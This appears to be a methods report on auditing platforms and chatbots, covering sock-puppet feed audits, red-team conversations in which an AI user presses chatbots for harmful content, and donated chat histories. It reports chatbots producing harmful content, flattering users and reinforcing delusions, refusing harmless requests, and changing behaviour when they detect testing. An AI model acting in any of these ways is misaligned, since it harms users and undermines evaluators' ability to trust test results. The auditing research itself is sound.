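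This design measures the total effect of displaying a different age, including indirect effects. The accounts follow the same rule for behaviour, but their actions may differ, because an account that receives different posts will like different posts, and the platform then responds to those likes. The design doesn't show which part of X's system is responsible, or how the feeds of real 55-year-olds differ from those of real 25-year-olds, since the two groups also behave differently.

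The same accounts provided a second comparison, between X's algorithmic feed and its chronological feed of followed accounts. Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the chronological feed and were 39 percent more common in the algorithmic one, at about 5.4 percent. The increase was 80 percent for left-leaning personas, but there was no clear difference for right-leaning personas. Right-leaning posts were 23 percent more common in the algorithmic feed, while left-leaning posts showed no clear change. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these figures reflect a different pool of posts as well as a different ranking.

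A new account can also serve as a control. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) investigated a fear among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube draws their children towards Russian. Research assistants in Bishkek labelled the language of 10,741 videos that YouTube had offered to test accounts. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to receive fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts. This rules out the explanation that YouTube merely lacked a sign of the child's preference, but it doesn't show the actual cause. Searches favoured Russian more strongly for children's topics, so the cartoons may have signalled the viewer's age more than their language. When the team repeated the audit in Algeria, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran rather than videos in French, and the team could not interpret the result without knowing what people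 there were worried about.

### When a repeated audit gives a different answer

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat audits of TikTok that other teams had published in 2022 and 2024. The work took about nine person-months over five months. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other's link did not work. TikTok's page structure had changed since the original studies and kept changing during the new one. The 2022 study had also given its test users an interest in a sports event that was long over by then.

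The earlier studies had found that following a creator shaped the feed most, and that watching a video for longer had about as much influence as liking it. In early 2025, watching had the strongest effect. The earlier studies had also found that watching beyond 75 percent of a video added little, but in the new audit, watching a video four times had a strong effect. The similarity between the feeds of identical accounts had fallen from 35 percent to 10 percent.

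Part of the difference may come from the methods rather than from a change in TikTok's algorithm. In some of the earlier experiments, test users spent less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on other videos. The choice of measure also mattered. By a strict measure of hashtag overlap, feeds were far less similar across countries than within the United States. The gap was much smaller with a looser measure, which gave about 65 percent similarity across countries and 80 to 90 percent within the United States.

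After the audit, the team used EU data protection law to request the test accounts' records from TikTok, a check that few audits include. The records matched what the accounts had watched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. TikTok's recommender may therefore have ignored the test accounts' likes and follows. If so, one of the study's main findings, that watching matters most, would apply to the website but perhaps not to the app, which most people use.

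### Scripted conversations with chatbots

Chatbot audits follow the same steps, with conversations in place of browsing sessions. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI at McGill University in May and June 2026. They took six categories of harm from a Canadian online safety bill, including incitement to violence and encouraging children to harm themselves, and defined ten kinds of harmful output within them. They tried to obtain each kind in English and in French, three times per system.

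Another AI model played a determined user who pressed for the harmful content over as many as 20 turns. A third model judged the replies, and people reviewed its judgements. The team tested both the API and the consumer website for three of the products, but only the website for Meta AI, which had no public API at the time. They ran 60 conversations with each of these seven systems, and the systems gave the harmful content in full in 145 of the 420, or 35 percent.

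| System | All conversations | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, API | 62% | 77% | 47% |
| Gemini, website | 67% | 70% | 63% |
| ChatGPT, API | 62% | 67% | 57% |
| ChatGPT, website | 38% | 33% | 43% |
| Claude, API | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude, website | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Meta AI, website | 5% | 10% | 0% |

The large differences between products are convincing, and language mattered much less than the choice of product. The smaller differences are not reliable. Claude failed four times on its website and once through its API, a gap that could easily be chance. The audit counted harmful replies but not needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. Meta AI's filter stopped 87 percent of conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours.

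Other audits imitate a more ordinary user. For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues wrote questions about nine conspiracy theories in the voice of a "casually curious" person and put them to seven chat systems in November 2024. Human coders marked each answer for ten features, such as whether it countered the theory with facts. Two coders agreed closely on whether an answer presented a theory as equal to the established account (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less closely on whether it expressed disapproval (0.65).

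Most of the systems usually countered the theories. The exceptions included the "Fun Mode" of the Grok chatbot, which often treated them as open questions, and Gemini, which gave a stock refusal to 36 questions. The systems gave a factual rebuttal to 78 percent of questions that assumed a theory was true and 73 percent of neutral questions, so the wording made little difference. But each test was a single question and answer, and a believer who argued back might have received different replies.

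Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots and AI search tools tested on real voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

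The Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran a test before the same election and found fault with 29 percent of answers to its generic English prompts, about twice the share in the nonprofit's test. The two tests used different questions, and the institute counted incomplete answers as faulty. The choice of products also affects the overall average. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the nonprofit's test, so leaving them out would have cut its figure sharply.

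### The API and the consumer product

Anthropic objected that part of the nonprofit's test had used its developer interface (API), where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. McQue reports that the testers said they had found comparable results on the web interface. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. An API and a website built on the same model can behave very differently, because the website may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or memory, and may switch between models. The testers' reply addresses the objection directly, and the best way to settle it would be to compare error counts for the same questions on each interface.

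*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared how two ChatGPT models behaved through the API and in the chat interface. An AI model played someone drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half went through the API, and for the other half, research assistants copied each message into the chat interface by hand. The research assistants then rated the replies for behaviours such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion or referring the user to help.

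ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, and it referred users to help only one-fortieth as often. The newer ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat interface, though the difference was smaller. Testers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to API results. OpenAI had documented the API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models' behaviour, so researchers had good reason to expect a closer match. The human ratings were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.41 between two raters' scores for individual behaviours in the same replies. But the main results held whichever human rater the team used, and also when an AI model did the rating.

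A chatbot can behave differently through its API and on its website for reasons other than the website's safeguards. In the McGill audit, ChatGPT failed in 62 percent of conversations through the API and 38 percent on the website. But the API ran GPT-5.3-chat, while the free website account mostly received the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and occasionally the more powerful GPT-5.5. The team also reached the APIs through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which could have affected the results. Steel and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model.

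Testing the website is the right way to study what the public sees. An API test is cheaper and easier to repeat, and it is the better choice for studying apps that other companies build on the API.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester holds 300 independent conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 percent. For *n* independent conversations without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

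Few testers write 300 different prompts. Suppose instead that they run 30 prompts ten times each. Runs of the same prompt tend to turn out alike, so each repeat adds less information about how the system would handle other prompts. Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation *ρ*. It is 0 if repeats of a prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With *m* runs per prompt, the effective sample size is

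*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0.5, this gives 300 / 5.5, or about 55 conversations. The upper bound rises to 3/55, about 5.5 percent.

The McGill results suggest that 0.5 is a realistic value for the correlation between repeats of the same test. ChatGPT failed in half of its 120 conversations, so two unrelated conversations would have different results half the time. The three repeats of a test did not all agree in 35 percent of cases. In each of those cases, two of the three possible pairs differed, so about 23 percent of all pairs differed. The correlation is therefore 1 − 0.23/0.50, or a little over 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for Gemini. These figures are rough, partly because the AI user wrote new messages in each run.

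A tester who finds no failures can't estimate *ρ* from the results, because every run came out the same. They have to use a value from a similar test or assume the worst case, *ρ* = 1, where only the 30 prompts count and the bound is about 10 percent.

New prompts therefore add more information than repeats when the aim is to generalise to other questions. Repeats measure how consistently a system answers the same question. If the 30 prompts are the only ones of interest, such as a fixed list of official questions about voting, all 300 runs count and the bound stays near 1 percent. Neither bound applies to kinds of prompt the tester left out.

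### From a failure rate to prevalence

A failure rate is the share of tested conversations that go wrong. To estimate prevalence, researchers multiply the failure rate for each type of prompt by that type's share of real conversations, and add up the results.

Suppose a chatbot fails 20 percent of the time when tested on a type of prompt that appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations. These failures would then occur in 0.20 × 0.0001 = 0.00002 of all conversations, or 2 in 100,000. A high failure rate in testing is therefore compatible with a low prevalence in use. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that prevalence would still mean 2,000 failures a day.

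An outside tester can estimate the first number, but the second comes from usage data. The tested prompts also have to resemble real prompts of the same type. The McGill figure of 35 percent applies to users who keep pressing for harmful content, and few people who mention self-harm or immigration to a chatbot do that. In NPR's own test, four of the five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pressed, but the test can't show how many voters press them. The nonprofit's figure of 13.9 percent is closer to everyday use because it comes from real voters' questions, but the nonprofit would still need to weight each question by how often people ask it.

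The same applies to recommendation systems. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) built a test user that learns by trial and error which actions steer TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic. The test user received twice as much negative content about mental health as a control. This result is useful to a regulator because it shows that a user's actions can push the feed towards such content, but it doesn't show how many teenagers act that way.

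### Changing products and conspicuous testers

During the McGill audit, Google released a new version of Gemini, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the full API test two months after the first. The overall failure rate rose only slightly, from 58 to 62 percent, but failures on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4, while failures on bullying of children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The samples are small, but a regulator who looked only at the overall rate would have missed both changes.

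Repeating a chatbot audit is cheap. The McGill team spent about $42 on API calls, though they also used a university's computers and discarded around 40 percent of their attempts because of faults in the AI user's messages. If testers save a dated copy of every reply, with the model version where the product displays it, later researchers can distinguish changes in the product from changes in how testers grade it.

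Most test accounts are new, and Morosini and colleagues point out that X may weigh details such as a displayed age differently for established users. When a chatbot has memory, one test conversation may also affect the next. The McGill team searched their transcripts for references to earlier conversations and found none, but memory could still have influenced the replies without an explicit mention. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep conversations separate, but this also removed the personal history that may matter most in the long relationships they were concerned about.

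Test users also behave more simply than people do. The TikTok accounts in the advertising audit had one interest each, whereas a real teenager has several. AI-driven users vary more than scripted ones, but nobody knows how closely GPT-4o's choices match those of the people it imitates. These differences from real users matter much less for comparing two groups of accounts that follow the same rule than for estimating how much toxic content a typical user sees.

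Finally, companies may recognise testers and treat them differently. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts too quickly for the team to run the audit. The team suspects that its proxy servers, some of which were not in the country the provider had stated, were the cause. Morosini and colleagues spaced out their accounts' actions to resemble human browsing and matched internet addresses to the stated locations, but still faced temporary locks. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Disguising the account well doesn't prevent this if the conversation looks artificial.

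Mosnar and colleagues want platforms to exempt legitimate research accounts from bans. An exemption would save researchers a lot of work, but if they had to register their accounts in advance, the company would know which users were testing it.

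## Conversation records donated by users

Users' accounts hold some of the usage data that testers lack. Several chatbots let people download their conversation history, and in a data donation, users consent to share that history with researchers. The researchers can then read what donors typed and how the chatbot replied, sometimes over several years. But people willing to share their conversations may use chatbots differently from everyone else.

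### From export request to labelled conversation

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, collected between December 2025 and February 2026. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited the donors through Clickworker, a platform where people do small online tasks for money, and paid them at least the local minimum wage for the time a donation was expected to take.

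A donor first requested an export of their ChatGPT account, which OpenAI supplies as a file of conversations with times and model names. On the study's website, the donor consented to the research and confirmed that the account was their own. A script in the donor's browser then removed names, email addresses and other direct identifiers, including the account profile, before the file left the donor's computer.

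The donations contained 202,590 conversations, too many to read, so an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, sorted them using the categories and instructions that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for their own reports. The researchers also used software to group similar conversations within each country, to find subjects that those categories were too broad to show. One researcher then labelled 194 conversations by hand without seeing the model's answers.

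Personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in every country, and work and coursework each made up about a fifth. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest subject in Pakistan, at 7.2 percent of conversations, while health was the largest in India and Brazil.

The labels for work, coursework and personal use matched the hand labels 88 percent of the time. The model did much worse at recognising "expressing", in which users share feelings or reflections. It found 78 percent of the conversations that the researcher had put in this category, but only 35 percent of those it placed there belonged. By the end of the period, it labelled about a fifth of all conversations as expressing. If the error rates from the hand check hold generally, the true share is nearer

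0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78 = 9 percent.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat the raw share as an upper bound. The evidence that the share grew is stronger than the evidence for its level. Among 449 people with long histories, it rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, so a change in who was using ChatGPT cannot explain the increase. But most of the expressive conversations the researchers read also contained a practical request, and the model may simply have reacted to users giving more personal background.

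### Five ways to obtain conversations

The great advantage of a full export is that donors wrote the conversations before they heard of the study. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, obtained 300 histories this way from people in the United States and four EU countries. They recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, offered up to $12, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The median donor in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample had 60 conversations, so more than half of those donors would not have qualified.

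Where a service has no convenient export, a browser extension can save the conversations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built one for Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, to collect chats for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. Donors installed it in Chrome, saved their chats, removed anything they wanted to keep private and uploaded the rest. Donors have more control this way than with a full export, but they can remove what the researchers most want to study.

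Donors can also pick individual conversations to share. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 553 such transcripts from Character.AI and the AI companion app Replika. They discarded very short transcripts and role play unconnected to the user's real identity. That left 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI, so the results provide little evidence about the role play for which many people use Character.AI.

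A fourth option is to buy access through a company that has already recruited donors. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used conversations from 2,626 Americans who had sold their ChatGPT or Gemini histories through Measure Protocol, a data provider. The researchers received more than 1.1 million prompts with direct identifiers removed. Recruiting so many people themselves would have taken much longer, but they could study only people who had joined the provider's panel.

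Finally, researchers can run a free chatbot themselves and keep the logs, as Zhao, Ren and colleagues did for WildChat, released in 2024. A later version contains 4.7 million conversations from about 2.6 million users, and anyone can download it. However, Karnam and colleagues found that around 95 percent of its users had a single conversation and only 837 met their study's activity requirements. WildChat identifies users by scrambled internet addresses, so one person on several networks may count as several users. Some users probably avoided private subjects because they knew other people would read their messages, while others may have used the chatbot to keep certain requests out of their own accounts.

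| Route | Example | What researchers receive | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account export | Karnam and colleagues | Years of stored conversations | Who agrees to donate |
| Browser extension | Zhang and colleagues | Saved conversations, less what donors remove | Who installs it, and what they remove |
| Chosen transcripts | Chu and colleagues | Single conversations | Which ones donors pick |
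| Data provider | Wang and colleagues | Conversations from a paid panel | Who joins the panel |
| Free chatbot access | WildChat | Everything typed on the researchers' site | A different product, and users who know they are being recorded |

### Following the same people over time

Long histories let researchers see changes that a snapshot would miss. In Karnam and colleagues' data, ChatGPT increasingly ended its replies with a question or a suggestion about what to do next. The share of conversations in which the user took up at least one such suggestion rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o.

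That could mean that users became more willing to follow ChatGPT's suggestions, or only that ChatGPT made more of them. Over the whole period, users followed a suggestion in 18.3 percent of exchanges and received one but did not follow it in 24.6 percent, so they accepted about 43 percent of the suggestions they received. Tracking this rate over time would help separate the two explanations. Longer conversations also give users more chances to accept at least one suggestion.

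Small samples limit the conclusions that even detailed records can support. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew on the full exports of 36 undergraduates, 10,536 messages in total, recruited with flyers at one American university. The students used ChatGPT less during holidays, as one would expect of a study tool. More surprisingly, students who received more apologies from ChatGPT in one week tended to use it more in the next. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students value seeing an error acknowledged and repaired. But workload could also explain the pattern. ChatGPT often apologises when a student disputes an answer, which probably happens most in weeks of heavy work, and a large assignment can easily last into the following week.

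They also modelled how long students kept using ChatGPT, using 23 explanatory variables for 36 people. A model with so many variables can fit such a small group closely by chance. Because each history ends on the day of the donation, the model also treats every student as having stopped using ChatGPT that day, including those who continued.

### Companionship and emotional use

Donated chats can show uses that people don't report when asked. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI in the United States. Only 11.8 percent chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 percent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 people who also donated chats, 92.9 percent had at least one conversation that an AI model classified as companionship. (The paper also gives a figure of 47.8 percent for people with another main purpose, which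 is hard to reconcile with this one.)

These measures have different thresholds, so none of them is the correct rate of companionship. One affectionate role play among a hundred conversations is enough to meet the third threshold. But a study that used only the survey question would have missed most of this behaviour.

People who used Character.AI for companionship reported lower well-being, whichever measure the researchers used. The researchers measured both at the same time, so they can't tell whether companionship lowered well-being or unhappy people sought it out.

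Chu and colleagues estimated how each chatbot in such conversations tends to respond when a user shows distress or asks for help. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give advice or practical support, while Replika more often asked questions. But the Replika transcripts came from people who had chosen what to share, and the GPT-4.1 conversations came from 110 participants in the researchers' own four-week study. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may therefore reflect the users and the setting as well as the chatbots.

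### Web searches and a problem with counting users

An export can also contain details of what the system did. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected exports from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including the 300 histories from *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They found that the chatbots searched the web increasingly often, but that searches accompanied only 6.1 percent of ChatGPT's replies and 2.6 percent of Claude's over the whole period.

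The team then sent 1,000 of the donated prompts to each company's API. Claude searched the web for 825 of them and ChatGPT's model for 140, whereas in the donated records ChatGPT searched more often than Claude. The two results are not directly comparable, because the researchers chose 500 of the prompts for having triggered a search in ChatGPT, and they tested models from 2026, while the donated histories include years when the chatbots searched less or not at all. The API test is the fairer comparison of the models because each received the same prompts, but the donated records are better evidence of how often users received an answer based on a search.

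Donated records are tempting to use for another kind of count, the share of people who have ever done something. In Wang and colleagues' panel, 1,745 of the 2,626 users, or 66 percent, had at least one conversation about finance in four months. But the average user had about 150 conversations, and an AI model did the sorting. Suppose that it wrongly labels only 0.5 percent of other conversations as financial. Someone with 150 conversations, none of them about finance, would still have a

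1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ = 53 percent

chance of at least one false label. Requiring several such conversations, or checking one by hand for each user, would make the count much more reliable.

### How a small difference in willingness distorts a sample

Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's users rely on it emotionally, and 4 percent of them would donate their conversations, compared with 2 percent of other users. Out of 10,000 users, 40 of the 1,000 who rely on it emotionally would donate, and so would 180 of the other 9,000. Users who rely on it emotionally would then make up 18 percent of the 220 donors, almost twice their share of all users. If they were more private than other users and donated at a rate of 1 percent, they would make up only 5 percent of donors.

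In general, if the true share is *p* and members of the group are *r* times as likely to donate as others, their share among donors is

*p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + 1 − *p*).

The number of donors doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting ten times as many donations in the same way would still produce an estimate of 18 percent, but with more precision.

The Character.AI study provides unusually good evidence about who donates, because the researchers also had survey answers from people who declined. About 21 percent of respondents donated, for $20 on top of the $4 they received for the survey. With other factors held constant, people were more likely to donate if they were single, had used the service for longer or were more willing to tell chatbots personal things, and less likely if they reported higher well-being. The paper's text describes donors as more intensive users, but in its regression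 higher intensity is strongly linked to a lower chance of donating. Whichever is correct, the donated chats probably contain more personal disclosure than those of respondents in general.

In studies of social media data donation, people often say they would share their records but don't complete the process. They have to request a file, wait for it, find it and upload it, and some give up at each stage. Willingness also tends to fall as the data become more sensitive. A chatbot history can resemble a diary or private messages more than a list of followed accounts, so surveys about donating social media data may overstate how many people would donate their chatbot history.

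Recruitment distorts the sample before anyone is asked to donate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited all their donors from a website where people make money online. Making money online was the subject of 5.7 percent of conversations in India and 5.9 percent in Pakistan, and they say the recruitment source probably inflated these figures. They also expect that a sample with more office workers would show more use for work.

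One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling users, keeping each user's conversations together. In India, women's share of coursework conversations was 8 percentage points higher than men's, but the 95 percent interval ran from 2 to 15 points, even though the data included almost 89,000 Indian conversations.

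### Weighting

Weighting gives more influence to donors from groups that the sample underrepresents. In the example above, 4 percent of emotional users donated, so each of those donors stands for 25 users. Each other donor stands for 50. The 40 emotional donors then represent 1,000 people and the 180 others represent 9,000, so emotional users make up the correct 10 percent of the weighted sample.

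In practice, researchers don't know those donation rates, so they usually weight donors by traits such as age and gender to match the population. This works only if donors and non-donors of the same age and gender are alike in whatever the study measures. If emotional users are equally common in every age group and twice as likely to donate in each, weighting by age leaves the estimate at 18 percent.

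The Indian figures show how much weighting can change an estimate when the relevant trait is known. Men made up 77 percent of the Indian donors. Coursework accounted for about 18 percent of men's conversations and 26 percent of women's, or about 20 percent overall if men and women had the same number of conversations per person. Weighting men and women equally would raise the overall share to 22 percent. But equal weights would be right only if half of India's ChatGPT users were women, and outsiders don't have an exact count. Census figures can't replace that count because they describe the whole population, not ChatGPT users.

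Researchers cannot weight a sample if they collect no information about their donors. The study of students recorded no demographic details, partly to protect privacy. A second paper on the same 36 students, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* by Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), says that the sample may lean towards science and engineering, but nobody can correct for this without knowing what the students studied.

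### The Heckman correction

The Heckman correction, named after the economist James Heckman, tries to deal with unmeasured traits as well, by modelling the decision to donate together with the outcome. In the first equation, a person donates if

*zγ* + *u* > 0,

where *z* contains measured traits such as age, *γ* is their influence on donating, and *u* is everything unmeasured. The second equation explains the outcome *y*, such as well-being:

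*y* = *xβ* + *e*.

Here *x* contains the explanatory factors, *β* their effects, and *e* the unmeasured influences. The trouble arises when *u* and *e* are correlated. Loneliness, for example, might make people both more willing to donate and less happy. The average outcome among donors is then

*xβ* + *ρ* × *σ* × *λ*(*zγ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between *u* and *e*, and *σ* is the spread of *e*. The function *λ* is largest for people whose measured traits made a donation unlikely. If such people donated anyway, something unmeasured probably pushed them to do so. Including *λ* in the second equation lets researchers estimate that influence and remove it.

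The standard version assumes that *u* and *e* follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional form of the bell curve. It also works much better if *z* includes something that affects whether people donate but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Researchers can create such a factor by randomizing the payment they offer, for example $10 to some people and $30 to others. The amount should affect how many people donate but be unrelated to how happy they were beforehand.

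Zhang and colleagues had no factor of this kind. Their donation equation used gender, age, relationship status and length of use, all of which also appear in their model of well-being. The correction therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve, which they could not test. The equation also left out willingness to disclose and intensity of use, two of the strongest predictors of donation in their comparison.

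The researchers also found the link between companionship and lower well-being in the full survey, so it doesn't depend on this correction alone. There they used people's stated reasons for using the chatbot and their descriptions of it, which didn't require a donation. The full survey doesn't provide similar support for the findings about what the chats contain, such as how often romantic role play occurs.

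### Missing conversations and missing details

Even a full export contains only the conversations still saved in the account. It normally omits those that the user deleted or held in a temporary mode that doesn't save them. People are most likely to delete or hide the conversations that embarrass them, so donated histories probably understate sensitive use. Researchers could get some idea of what is missing by asking donors whether they had deleted anything and roughly what it concerned.

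Some people also use several products. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that their study misses people who reach AI through WhatsApp, a search engine or Gemini. A donor with a separate account at work may appear to use ChatGPT only at home.

Exports differ between companies too. Amani and colleagues converted four formats into one and had to leave some fields empty. DeepSeek's files, for example, didn't include the search terms the chatbot used. Grok's records listed about 41 search results per reply but less than one citation. Without access to the company's systems, it is hard to know whether Grok rarely cited its sources or the export left citations out.

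Exports also leave out what donors did with the answers, and most of these studies relied on AI models to interpret donors' intentions. Adding a short questionnaire about a few recent conversations would improve the data with little extra effort, as long as donors still remember those conversations.

### Other people in the conversations

Donors write about other people, who have not agreed to take part. One conversation in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample describes a long-distance relationship in detail. The donor consented to its use in research, but the partner presumably knew nothing about it. People also paste in emails, school reports and messages from colleagues. Software can remove a name, but a description of someone's job, illness and family may still identify them to anyone who knows them.

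For that reason, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not publish the conversations. They released the labels, which let others recalculate the results, and they offer academics limited access to the text under an agreement not to identify anyone. Karnam and colleagues will delete their data within three years of the project's end. Both decisions protect donors and the people they mention but make it harder for others to check how the conversations were classified.

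Researchers may also send the conversations through other companies. The study of four countries sent text to OpenAI and Google for classification and grouping, under terms that forbid its use for training. Zhang and colleagues processed the raw chats with a model on their own computers and sent summaries to an outside model, which exposes less of the conversations.

### What anonymised logs still reveal

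A conversation can reveal personal information about its author even after names are removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages. Its 1,057 donors came from the same four countries as those in the study described above and were recruited through the same platform, so many of them probably took part in both.

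The researchers then removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked an AI model to guess each person's age group, gender and country from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of each group's members that the model correctly identified. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. For country and gender, the first 5 percent of a person's conversation history contained most of the useful information.

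The result for country is partly unsurprising, since someone who writes in Portuguese is more likely to be Brazilian than Nigerian, and removing names wouldn't hide that. The filter used to exclude messages also didn't target place names, so some may have remained. The result for gender is more worrying for researchers who rely on redaction, because it seems to come from what people write about and how they write.

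The model also often made systematic errors. It misidentified half of the women as men, apparently because it associated technical subjects with men. It failed to identify about half of the Pakistani users as Pakistani, often labeling them American or British, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella therefore describe a loss of privacy for people who fit the model's stereotypes and a risk that others will be treated as someone they are not.

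The study didn't try to identify the donors. Guessing that someone is a young man in India leaves hundreds of millions of candidates. But each further correct guess reduces that number, and a history that mentions a person's town, employer and illness may leave only one. Running a script that deletes names is therefore not enough for researchers to promise anonymity. Several of these teams wisely treated the data as sensitive even after removing identifiers.

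### The legal right to one's own data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives donors a right to much of this information. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them and obtain a copy. Article 20 lets them receive a machine-readable copy of data they provided and pass it on to someone else. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can't charge for an ordinary request.

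Article 20 describes almost exactly what a donor does, but it is narrower than Article 15. It applies only where the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. It covers what users provided, which certainly includes their prompts, but not the company's inferences about them, such as a guess at their interests, which Article 15 can cover. Neither article gives researchers a right of their own, so each donor has to make the request. The researchers then need a legal basis for holding what they receive, and stricter rules apply to information about health, religion or politics.

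The GDPR also gives fewer donors a right to access their data than the studies' descriptions suggest. Half of the participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* lived in the United States, where the regulation generally doesn't give them that right. They could take part because OpenAI also offers its export tool there. OpenAI could more easily remove fields from the tool, or withdraw it, in the United States than in Germany or Italy.

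Two recent developments concern when a company may refuse a person's request for their data. The first is Case C-526/24, *Brillen Rottler*. A man signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data 13 days later, and demanded compensation when the company refused. The company argued that he did this routinely to make money. In 2026 the EU's Court of Justice held that even a person's first request can be abusive, but that the company must prove the abuse, for instance by showing that the person made the request only to create a claim for compensation.

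Data donation looks quite different, because donors want the data and researchers pay them whether or not the company breaks the law. The court had also ruled in 2023 that people don't have to give a reason for an access request, in a case about a patient who wanted his dental records in order to sue. A company that cited *Brillen Rottler* to refuse a donor's request would therefore have a weak case.

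The second development, which could matter more, is a set of changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One change would let companies refuse an Article 15 request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal would also make it easier for companies to show that a request is excessive, and its explanatory text describes very broad requests as excessive.

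A donor who asks for a whole history for research is making a broad request for a purpose other than protecting their data. The proposal would still let a company refuse only if the request is abusive, and helping a university study is hard to describe as abuse. But a company could refuse first and leave the donor to complain to a regulator, which few people would do for a payment of $5. An explicit statement that research donations are legitimate would remove most of the uncertainty. Without one, donors could still use Article 20, because the proposed test of purpose applies only to Article 15. They could still get the prompts they had typed, but might lose access to what the company had inferred from them.

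## Surveys, browsing panels and records held by other businesses

Donated conversations show in detail what a few hundred or a few thousand people used a chatbot for, but not how many others do the same. Three other sources cover more people in less detail. Surveys collect what people remember and are willing to admit. Browsing panels record which pages their members visited, and sometimes what was on those pages. Businesses that stand between users and AI services, such as payment firms and marketing agencies, hold records about their own customers.

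### How wording changes the answer

In a probability survey, researchers select people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) put several questions about AI to 5,119 US adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Depending on the question, people who use AI made up a third or two-thirds of the same sample:

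| Question, in short | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| How often do you interact with AI? | 66% several times a week or more |
| Do you ever read AI summaries above search results? | 60% yes, 10% not sure |
| Do you ever use an AI chatbot? | 49% yes |
| How often do you use a chatbot? | 34% several times a week or more |
| Do you use chatbots for emotional support or advice? | 10% yes |
| Do you use chatbots for companionship? | 4% yes |

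The question about interacting with AI starts with "Just your impression" and lets respondents decide what counts. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 56 percent said they interacted with AI several times a week or more. Few can have meant chatbots, so the question is a poor measure of chatbot use.

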